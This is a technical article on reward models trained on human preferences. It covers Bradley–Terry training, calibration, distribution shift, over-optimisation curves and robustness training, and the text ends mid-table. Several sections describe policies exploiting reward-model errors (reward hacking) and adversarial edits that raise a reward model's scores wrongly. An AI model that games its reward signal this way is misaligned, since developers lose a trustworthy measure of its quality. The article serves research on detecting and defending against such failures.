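# Robustness and accuracy trade-offs in reward models trained on human preferences

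## How reward models are trained and what accuracy and robustness mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to reflect how much people would like the response. Developers fit it to human judgements, then use its scores to train a language model, called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because many qualities of a good answer, such as tact or the right amount of detail, are hard to write down as rules but fairly easy for people to recognise when they compare two answers.

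RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats it as one part of a longer training process, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, as is often possible in mathematics and code. A learned reward model still supplies the training signal for tone, helpfulness and much of safety, where such checks are not possible.

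### From comparisons to a trained policy

Developers start with a language model they have already fine-tuned on good example answers. The model generates two responses to each of many prompts, and an annotator marks the better one. Each prompt's two responses, together with the annotator's label, are called a preference pair.

In the first stage, developers fit the reward model to these pairs. They usually take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number. Lambert notes that most practitioners make only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

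In the second stage the reward model stays fixed. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. With nothing to hold it back, this process would push the policy towards whatever scores highest, sensible or not. The objective therefore includes a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model:

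$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities that $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ assign to responses differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this penalty counts. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* that the penalty preserves variety in the policy's answers and keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

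The best policy under this objective has a known form, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out in their survey:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

The optimal policy weights each response by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$, so errors in the score are exponentiated too. With $\beta$ at 0.2, a response that the reward model overrates by one point becomes $e^5$, or about 148, times as probable as it should be relative to a correctly scored response. Practical algorithms only approximate this optimum. A larger $\beta$ reduces the effect, but the policy then also learns less from correct scores.

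Raheja and Pochhi identify two approximations in this pipeline. Fitting the reward model reduces comparisons between responses to one score per response, and training the policy relies on the model's scores for responses that no annotator compared. The first approximation becomes less reliable when labels conflict, and the second when prompts are new or the policy changes.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

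To get from comparisons to numbers, most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the reward gap $\Delta$, the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the other:

$$P(\text{labelled winner preferred}) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of being preferred. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the predicted probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The formula also implies that preferences are transitive, so if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they should tend to prefer A to C. Raheja and Pochhi point out that real preferences are sometimes cyclic because different qualities decide different comparisons.

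Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the label:

$$L = -\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\left(1-\sigma(\Delta)\right)$$

The second expression, the gradient, measures how strongly one pair affects the model. Training on a pair raises the labelled winner's score and lowers the loser's, with a strength equal to the probability the model had assigned to the opposite outcome.

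For a pair with a reward gap of Δ = 2, the model gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.88, the loss is 0.127 and the gradient has size 0.12. If the annotator had clicked on the wrong response, the scores would be the same, but the gap would count as −2. The loss would rise to 2.127 and the gradient to 0.88, 7.4 times as large. The ratio between the two gradients is $e^{\Delta}$, so it rises quickly as the model grows more confident.

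| Reward gap | Probability of the higher-scoring response | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label is flipped | Ratio of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 55 |

Labels that contradict a model's confident predictions therefore have the strongest effect on its training. This corrects the model when its prediction is wrong but harms it when the label is wrong, and the formula does not distinguish between the two cases. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) raised a related concern that, with a variant of the loss that requires a minimum gap, a very high loss can push the model away from predictions that were already correct.

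Labels on similar pairs usually disagree, so some push the reward gap $\Delta$ up and others push it down. If a share $p$ of the labels on some type of pair favours response A, these pushes balance where $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, which gives $\Delta=\log(p/(1-p))$. For a 70/30 split, the gap is about 0.85. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the reward model reproduces the frequencies in the labels, whatever produced them.

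### Accuracy and calibration

Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen, unaltered preference pairs in a test set that the reward model ranks the same way as the labels. Most benchmarks report this figure. It depends only on which response gets the higher reward, so ranking the better response ahead by 0.01 counts the same as ranking it ahead by 10. The test labels also come from people who make mistakes and disagree with each other (annotator agreement was about 63% and 73% in two early projects), so a perfect score would not mean the model has perfect judgement.

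Calibration also depends on the size of the gap between the two responses' scores. A reward model is calibrated if, among all the pairs where it gives one response a probability of 0.88, people prefer that response 88% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by predicted probability, takes the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of cases. If the model assigns a probability of 0.88 on a thousand pairs and people agree on only 700, the difference for that bin is 0.18.

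A reward model's calibration can change without any change in its accuracy. Multiplying every score by three leaves the rankings, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged, but it widens a gap of 2 to 6 and raises the predicted probability that the higher-scored response is preferred from 0.88 to 0.998. Tripling the scores also has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by three. *DDO-RM* (2026) acknowledges that its proposed method, which shapes the policy directly from reward values, is therefore more sensitive to poor calibration than methods that use only the order of the responses.

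In practice, well-calibrated reward models also tend to be accurate. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured both properties on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the reward model must pick the best of four responses. They converted the four scores into probabilities with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that handles more than two responses, and found a positive but imperfect correlation between calibration and accuracy. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact, checkable constraints. They tentatively suggest that this is because a small error makes a mathematical answer wrong, whereas safety and relevance vary by degree, which a score can reflect.

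Both measures are also specific to the set of prompts and responses on which they are computed. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) notes that a model calibrated on one distribution is not guaranteed to be calibrated on another.

### Four demands under one name

Researchers use "robustness" for at least four properties of a reward model, and a result about one of them says little about the rest.

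A reward model is stable under rewording if its score stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. *reWordBench* (2025) tested reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, an earlier benchmark on which the leading models reach 95% or more. Meaning-preserving changes reversed many of the models' rankings of responses, in many cases pushing accuracy below chance, and changing only the format of mathematical answers could reduce accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Stability is not enough on its own, because a model that gives every response the same score is perfectly stable. *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a study of models that score mathematical reasoning step by step, therefore also requires the score to fall substantially when an edit changes the meaning, for instance by inserting an invented step. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied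 models that score visual records of a task against a written instruction, and found that some were more accurate on average but changed their verdict when the instruction was paraphrased, while others were stable but systematically wrong.

Accuracy under distribution shift is how well a reward model predicts preferences on prompts and responses that differ in kind from its training data. A model trained on casual chat may have to score answers to legal questions, or the responses may come from a newer and more capable policy. The second stage of RLHF itself causes such a shift, because every update changes what the policy writes. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's responses.

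Making a reward model robust to a policy that seeks high scores is harder than making it accurate on new data, because such a policy favours responses that the model overrates. Suppose a policy writes 100 equally good responses, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The top-scoring response will be overrated by about 2.5 on average, even though the expected error across all the responses is zero. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that accuracy on held-out comparisons cannot by itself guarantee good behaviour once a policy optimises the score. The resulting failure, called over-optimisation, occurs when continued training raises the score while true quality stalls or falls.

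One way to test this resistance is with responses written to exploit known weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a sound answer and a "hacked" one. The models' average rates of scoring the sound answer higher ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, but one model's rate was only 21.4% on an attack labelled "hedge stripping". A policy under training can find attacks outside a fixed set, so *Reward Under Attack* adds a test in which researchers train a policy on the reward and check whether its real accuracy rises too.

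A reward model tolerates label noise if it learns the right ranking even though some of its training labels are wrong. This kind of robustness concerns the data the model learns from, whereas rewording, distribution shift and score-seeking policies change what the finished model has to score. Researchers measure it by corrupting labels on purpose, training on the result and testing on clean labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) did this with data in which annotators also said how strongly they preferred a response. With a quarter of the labels corrupted at random, its models stayed competitive with the uncorrupted baseline on two benchmarks. This test doesn't show how well the same models would score paraphrases or responses from a score-seeking policy.

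### Wrong labels and differing people

Label noise refers to labels that do not match what the annotator or population prefers. Wang and colleagues give a likely example from a widely used dataset. For a question about how to study efficiently for a test, one response gave a paragraph of sensible advice and the other was only "That's a tough one." The dataset labels the second response as better, but ten reward models trained on that dataset scored it 5.86 points lower than the first on average.

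Disagreement between annotators is different from labelling error. Lambert contrasts two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation, one brisk and one warm. Two annotators could choose differently and each report their own preference correctly, so more careful labelling would not remove the conflict.

The Bradley–Terry loss treats disagreement between people and labelling errors alike. Where labels split 70/30, minimising the loss gives a reward gap of 0.85 in either case. If 30% of people prefer the other response, that gap is correct and the model is calibrated to the population. If everyone prefers the same response and 30% of the labels are mistakes, the gap is far too small. Telling the two cases apart takes information beyond the labels, such as who gave each label or whether the same person would give it again. Liu and colleagues add that the choice of target comes before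 the choice of method. An average over all users, a separate score for each group and a compromise between groups are different quantities, and a model can be accurate for one of them and inaccurate for another.

### Where the demands might collide

A reward model can become more robust without losing accuracy. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reports that training with a small share of examples (5%) aimed at the model's own failures made it more robust to altered inputs with minimal loss of usefulness, though the paper explicitly does not claim universal robustness. The two goals may still conflict. If the test set's annotators tend to favour longer answers, a model that learns to ignore length may lose accuracy on that test, even though it gives a policy one less thing to exploit. And a pair with a high loss may be a rare case that the model has yet to learn, which is a reason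 to give it more weight, or it may be mislabelled, which is a reason to give it less.

Which of these demands compete with held-out accuracy or with each other, and how, depends on what each method does to the scores and to the weight of each label. The discussion starts with what happens when the prompts and the policy move away from the training data.

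## Why accuracy falls as prompts and policies change

A reward model can face distribution shift in prompts or in responses. Prompt shift happens when people ask for different things, and response shift happens when the answers change, even if the prompts stay the same. Developers can reduce prompt shift by collecting comparisons on a broad mix of prompts. Response shift is harder to avoid because policy training causes it.

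*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that response shift can reduce a reward model's accuracy even with unlimited comparisons. A reward model generally can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in the data, which is usually not the best one for a later policy's responses.

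They illustrate this with a toy problem in which each "response" is a point on a plane and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The network ranked pairs from the starting policy well, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward improved at first and then got worse. A more flexible network could fit the true reward more closely, but it would still have few examples from the region where the policy ends up.

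### Measuring the two shifts separately

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, an early experiment, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) separated the two kinds of shift. They used an open reward model and human comparisons between summaries, where the prompts were the texts to summarise and the responses were the summaries. They translated the prompts, the responses or both from English into French, Spanish and German, kept the original labels, and averaged the results over the three languages.

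| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, about three times as much as translating the prompts did. It also worsened calibration, whereas translating only the prompts slightly improved it.

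Translation produces only one size of shift, so LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, at rates they could vary. Under light corruption of the responses, accuracy fell faster than the model's confidence, which left the model overconfident. Under heavy corruption, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on unaltered text. But a model that gives every pair a probability near 50% can be well calibrated and still be useless for training. If the same pattern holds when policies change, a reward model is most misleading on responses that are only somewhat unfamiliar.

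Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected, possibly because the model scored the summaries largely without using the source text. Such a model would look robust to prompt shift, but it could give a high score to a fluent summary of the wrong article.

These results come from one 2023 model on one task. LeVine and colleagues state that they don't claim random word changes represent any real-world shift, and they note that heavy corruption may make the original labels wrong.

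*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared two reward signals on 25,600 answers per run from a policy in training, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, as its answers changed. The paper's own reward tracked the true accuracy of the answers about twice as closely as the alternative did. Its average also stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy did not learn to inflate it. Response shift therefore doesn't always ruin calibration. But the run was short, and answers were checked against an answer key, which is a more definite target than human preference.

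### How large the error can become

A short calculation links a reward model's error on its training data to its error on the policy's responses. Let $e(x,y)$ be the model's score minus the true reward. Let $D_{\mathrm{train}}$ be the distribution of prompts and responses in the training data, and $D_\pi$ the distribution of the prompts and responses that the policy produces. The ratio $w = D_\pi/D_{\mathrm{train}}$ gives how many times more common an example is under the policy than in training. An average over the policy's examples equals a weighted average over the training examples:

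$$\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\mathrm{train}}}[w\,e]$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e]\right| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\mathrm{train}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\mathrm{train}}}[e^2]}$$

The second factor is the root of the training mean squared error, $L$. For the first, $w$ averages 1 over the training data, so its mean square is 1 plus its variance. That variance is the definition of the chi-square divergence, $\chi^2$, between the two distributions. This gives the coverage bound:

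$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e]\right| \le \sqrt{L\,(1+\chi^2)}$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the training error $L$ is 0.01. With no shift, the average error is at most 0.1. This bound rises to 0.2 at a divergence of 3 and to 1.0 at a divergence of 99, where it is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1.0 on this scale.

The last case can occur. Suppose a reward model is exactly right on 99% of its training responses and wrong by one point on the other 1%. Its mean squared error is only 0.01, so a test on data like the training data would barely show the problem. But if the policy moves entirely to that 1%, the divergence is 99 and the average error is 1.

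In other cases the bound is far too high. Suppose a policy devotes 1% of its responses to a type that made up one in a million of the training responses, and otherwise behaves as before. The divergence is about 100, but the policy's average error can't exceed about 0.11, because 99% of its responses are still familiar. The bound also counts harmless errors, such as adding the same amount to the reward for every response to a prompt. Developers can't normally calculate $L$, because they have preference labels and not true rewards. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining how small errors grow than for guaranteeing a particular model's accuracy.

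*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) builds this bound into a larger result about how far the objective measured in training can be from the true one. The result separates the errors that come from sampling a limited number of prompts and responses, from reward shift, and from how developers estimate the KL penalty. More prompts and responses shrink only the sampling error.

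They also split the amplification factor, $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, into one factor for prompts and one for the policy, and show that it is at most their product. If prompt shift alone could double the error and response shift alone could multiply it by five, the two together could multiply it by ten. With a training error of 0.01, the combined shift would make the bound useless, although neither shift would alone. The policy factor uses the prompt on which the policy has changed most, so a large change on one kind of prompt can determine its value.

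The third source of error is the KL penalty. Developers usually estimate it from the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and under the starting model. They often clip this log ratio at a threshold to keep training stable. Once a response reaches the threshold, further increases in its probability add nothing to the penalty, even though such responses contribute most to the divergence. Tang and colleagues advise choosing the threshold so that the share of clipped responses falls as the sample grows.

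### Accurate for the wrong reasons

Causal confusion is one way a reward model can develop the large errors on rare inputs that the bound allows. The model relies on a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour in the training data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots, where they knew the true reward and could check the result.

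In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, so the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position usually gave the same ranking. The reward model learned something close to the signed difference. It correctly ranked feeding above spilling, but it gave even higher scores to moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

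A reward model reached 97.6% accuracy on held-out comparisons, but the policy trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. On a reaching task, the reward model's accuracy was 96.6%, but its policy succeeded in 10% of attempts because the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. The policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 83%. The learned reward scored the poor policies higher than the good ones, so the fault lay in the reward, not the policy training. The researchers had supplied 52,326 comparisons, so a shortage of data is an unlikely explanation. On a simpler task, where the true reward depended mainly on a robot's forward speed, more comparisons did make the learned reward roughly match the true one.

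Tien and colleagues then measured how far each learned reward was from the true reward, using a distance that ignores differences that don't affect which policy is best. They calculated this distance twice, once on the reward model's training data and once on data from policy optimisation.

| Reward model | Distance on training data | Distance on the optimised policy's data |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
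| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Trained on noise-free labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Trained on noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The larger network was closer to the truth than the smaller one on the training data but further from it on the optimised policy's data. The order of the models trained with and without label noise also reversed between the two datasets. In both comparisons, a developer who picked the model that best fitted the training data would have picked the one that was worse on the optimised policy's data. The differences are modest, particularly for label noise, and the networks were small and used a few dozen hand-chosen features. These results show that the reversal can happen, but not how often it happens in language models.

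### Over-optimisation curves

The classic measurements for language models come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels to track quality throughout training would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

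They optimised in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

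The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d=\alpha/\beta$, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula on values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it still predicted well when they tested it up to 60,000. By comparison, with a training error of 0.01, the coverage bound already reaches 1.0 at about $n=200$, because $1+\chi^2$ is about $n/2$ for best-of-$n$.

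The fall in true quality matters more than the slowdown before it. Selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors, so the chosen responses will tend to be worse than their scores suggest. But Gao and colleagues show that if the errors were independent of true quality and normally distributed, a higher score would still mean higher quality on average, so selection would bring smaller gains without reducing quality. The actual decline therefore needs another cause, such as errors that grow as the policy reaches unfamiliar responses.

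Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave results little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty worked much like stopping early, since it did not raise the gold score available at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

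Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train the policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a reward with several components and a controller that rebalances them when one starts to dominate. The policy's win rate on a chatbot benchmark kept improving with the controller, but fell by 8 to 9 points between the second and fifth passes over the data without it. The two runs were within a point of each other during the first pass, so a short experiment would not have shown the difference.

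Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Letting the policy move further helps only until $K$ reaches about $\log M$. After that, the comparisons contain too little information to guide it, and over-optimisation becomes a risk. Aouad and colleagues derive this rule from a simplified model in which the responses' true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and report that the rule explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

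Because of the logarithm, adding data improves results slowly. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the achievable improvement requires raising the number of comparisons, $M$, to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. However, the theory assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about which responses are good. Pairs from a partly trained policy don't fit that assumption, because the policy has already learned something about what people prefer.

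### Fresh labels and importance weighting

The most direct remedy for response shift is to sample new pairs from the current policy, ask annotators to compare them, and retrain the reward model. Tang and colleagues point out that this more relevant data can both improve the model's fit and bring the training distribution closer to the policy's.

A modest number of fresh labels could lower the coverage bound. If half the training data comes from the current policy, no response can be more than twice as common under the policy as in the data. This caps $1+\chi^2$ at 2, however far the policy has moved from its starting point. With a training error of 0.01, the bound falls to 0.14. If only a tenth of the data is fresh, the cap is 10 and the bound is 0.32. These figures assume that the training error stays at 0.01 on the new mixture, which may be optimistic if the new responses are harder to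 compare. The benefit is also temporary, because the policy changes again as soon as training resumes.

Ackermann and colleagues regard repeated labelling as costly and slow, and propose importance weighting, which reuses the old comparisons. Before retraining, they multiply the loss on each pair by how much more probable its two responses have become:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y^+|x)\,\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}$$

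Here $y^+$ is the response labelled better, $y^-$ the other one, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model that wrote both. A pair counts nine times as much if each response is three times as probable under the current policy as under the starting model, and one ninth as much if each is a third as probable. On average, the weighted loss on the old pairs equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy, if people would judge any given pair the same way. The method requires the starting model's probability for every response, which developers may not have if they bought or downloaded their comparisons.

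Weighting makes this correction but increases variance, because a few pairs can dominate the loss. A language model writes a response one word fragment, or token, at a time, and the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the policy makes every token 2% more probable, a 100-token response becomes about 7.2 times as probable, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 52.

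Dividing the number of pairs by the mean square of their weights gives a standard approximation of how many equally weighted pairs would be as informative. Each weight covers two responses, so this mean square is $(1+\chi^2)^2$ if the divergence $\chi^2$ is the same for every prompt. Ten thousand pairs are then about as informative as 625 equally weighted pairs at a divergence of 3, and about as informative as one pair at a divergence of 99. Importance weighting therefore works best when the policy has changed only a little, which is also when the reward model needs the least correction.

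Ackermann and colleagues control the variance by raising the weights to a small power, which brings back some of the bias. In their language model experiments the power was 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They also retrained the reward model only once or twice, each time moving the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy.

On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6%, as judged by a gold reward model. A separate experiment suggests that much of the gain came from moving the reference point, which alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding importance weighting gave 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two. Each figure in this experiment comes from a single run, and repeated runs in the main comparison varied by about 2 to 3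 points, so the first retraining's extra 1.1 points could be chance. Weakening the KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

Fresh labels can reveal that people dislike something the policy has only recently begun to do, but importance weighting can't, because it only changes how much each existing comparison counts in training. It also amplifies any mistakes in the labels it emphasises. A mislabelled pair with a weight of 52 affects the reward model as much as 52 copies of that pair with a weight of 1.

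## Training against changes of wording and adversarial edits

New human labels are expensive, and importance weighting can only reuse old ones. A cheaper option is to train the reward model on responses altered in ways whose effect on the score should be clear. A paraphrase should score about the same as the original, and a bad answer should not gain points from misspellings or an added sentence about another subject. Programs and language models can produce many such examples without new human comparisons.

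Every method of this kind teaches the reward model to ignore some feature, which can lower held-out accuracy if that feature helped predict the test labels.

### How changes of wording affect leading models

*reWordBench* alters RewardBench's preference pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes wrap the text in a fixed template, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitate the noise of real use, such as typing errors, speech-recognition mistakes, or translation into Spanish and back. The rest are specific to particular subjects, such as renaming the variables in code. Most changes affect both responses alike, so even if they make the writing worse, the better response should remain better than the other.

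The researchers tested ten of the top reward models on RewardBench. Seven give each response a score, and three are language models that read both responses and pick one. Small and large models of both types lost accuracy. The scoring model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes, so RewardBench may be a poor guide both to how good the models are and to which is best. Some changes left most rankings intact but greatly shifted the scores, which could still destabilise policy training.

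In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every correct solution gives its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one gives it under a heading. A model could therefore rank all these pairs correctly by checking only the format. Swapping the two formats caused the fall from above 95% to 73% mentioned earlier. A model that relied on format alone would have fallen to zero, so the mathematics must also have influenced the scores.

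### A penalty on score differences between paraphrases

To make a reward model more stable, *reWordBench* adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r(x,y)-s)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\right]$$

Here $s$ is a human rating of response $y$, $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of $y$ by a language model, and $\alpha$, usually 10, sets the strength of the penalty. The first term fits the ratings, and the second penalizes the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. This model learns from ratings of single responses, so the first term is a squared error instead of the Bradley–Terry loss that most reward models use.

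A simplified case shows what the penalty does. Suppose the rating is $s=q+\gamma f$, where $q$ measures the content and $f$ some feature of the wording. Let $q$ and $f$ be uncorrelated with variance 1, and suppose a paraphrase keeps $q$ but replaces $f$ with an independent value. If the model gives $f$ a weight of $b$, the part of the loss that depends on $b$ is $(\gamma-b)^2+2\alpha b^2$. The best weight is

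$$b=\frac{\gamma}{1+2\alpha}$$

When $\alpha$ is 10, the model keeps less than 5% of the weight that would best predict the ratings. This happens whether the wording misled the annotators or they had good reason to value it, as with clearer phrasing.

The table compares models trained with and without the penalty on the original RewardBench pairs and on the altered ones.

| Category | Original pairs, standard model | Original pairs, with penalty | Altered pairs, standard model | Altered pairs, with penalty |
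|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every category, by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. On altered pairs, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 4.3 points in three categories but fell by 2.2 points in Safety.

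The paper's main measure of robustness is the drop in accuracy between original and altered pairs, which shrank in all four categories. But the drop can also shrink when accuracy on the original pairs falls. In Safety, it shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points even though the model became less accurate on both sets. The researchers suggest that accuracy fell because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. As they acknowledge, the data contained no explicit coding or arithmetic examples either, yet accuracy on altered Reasoning pairs improved.

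The penalty also seems to do something other than teach the model about paraphrases. In Chat Hard, the drop caused by paraphrasing hardly changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the drop caused by all other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9. In Reasoning, the paraphrase drop grew slightly. This may be because the penalty reduces the model's reliance on surface features in general. A model trained with the paraphrases as ordinary rated examples, instead of with the penalty, was less accurate on altered pairs in every category.

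The researchers then used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses, and also fine-tuned a policy on the chosen responses. The penalised model led to better outputs in every setting, winning up to 59% of comparisons. The same language model wrote the training paraphrases and judged these comparisons, so part of the advantage could reflect its bias toward certain wording. Still, the penalised model appears to have been more useful, despite its lower accuracy on the original test.

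### Adversarial training step by step

In adversarial training, developers look for changes to a text that wrongly raise a particular model's score, then train the model to resist them, whereas paraphrases are not chosen to exploit a model's weaknesses. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared several versions of adversarial training on reward models and search systems.

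The tests used four kinds of edit: simple changes to characters and words, token swaps guided by the model's gradients, word swaps suggested by a masked language model (a model trained to fill in missing words), and inserted sentences on unrelated subjects. The first three attacks edit the worse of two responses and succeed if it then scores higher than the better one. The sentence attack succeeds if the inserted text raises a good response's score by any amount.

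Training against these edits works as follows:

1. Take a batch of ordinary preference pairs and compute the Bradley–Terry loss.
2. Make a copy of each response with a single edit.
3. Score the copies, and add a penalty wherever a copy $\tilde y$ outscores its original $y$:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\;r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

4. Update the model to reduce the sum of the loss and the penalty, with $w$ setting how much the penalty counts.

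The penalty applies only when a garbled copy scores higher than the original. The copy can still score lower, as it probably should, so the model doesn't have to ignore wording altogether. The paraphrase penalty in *reWordBench* applies to a difference in either direction.

Another version slightly shifts the numbers that represent each token inside the network, instead of changing words. The shift is in a direction that raises the loss, and the model trains on both the clean and the shifted input. The combined method uses these shifts along with the simple edits, the gradient-guided swaps and the inserted sentences.

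The table shows results for a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The attack columns give success rates, so lower is better. Clean loss is the ordinary loss on unaltered development data, and accuracy is an average over two benchmarks.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentences | Clean loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 0.184 | 63.3% |
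| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 0.174 | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 0.176 | 63.2% |
| Shifted representations | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 0.174 | 63.3% |
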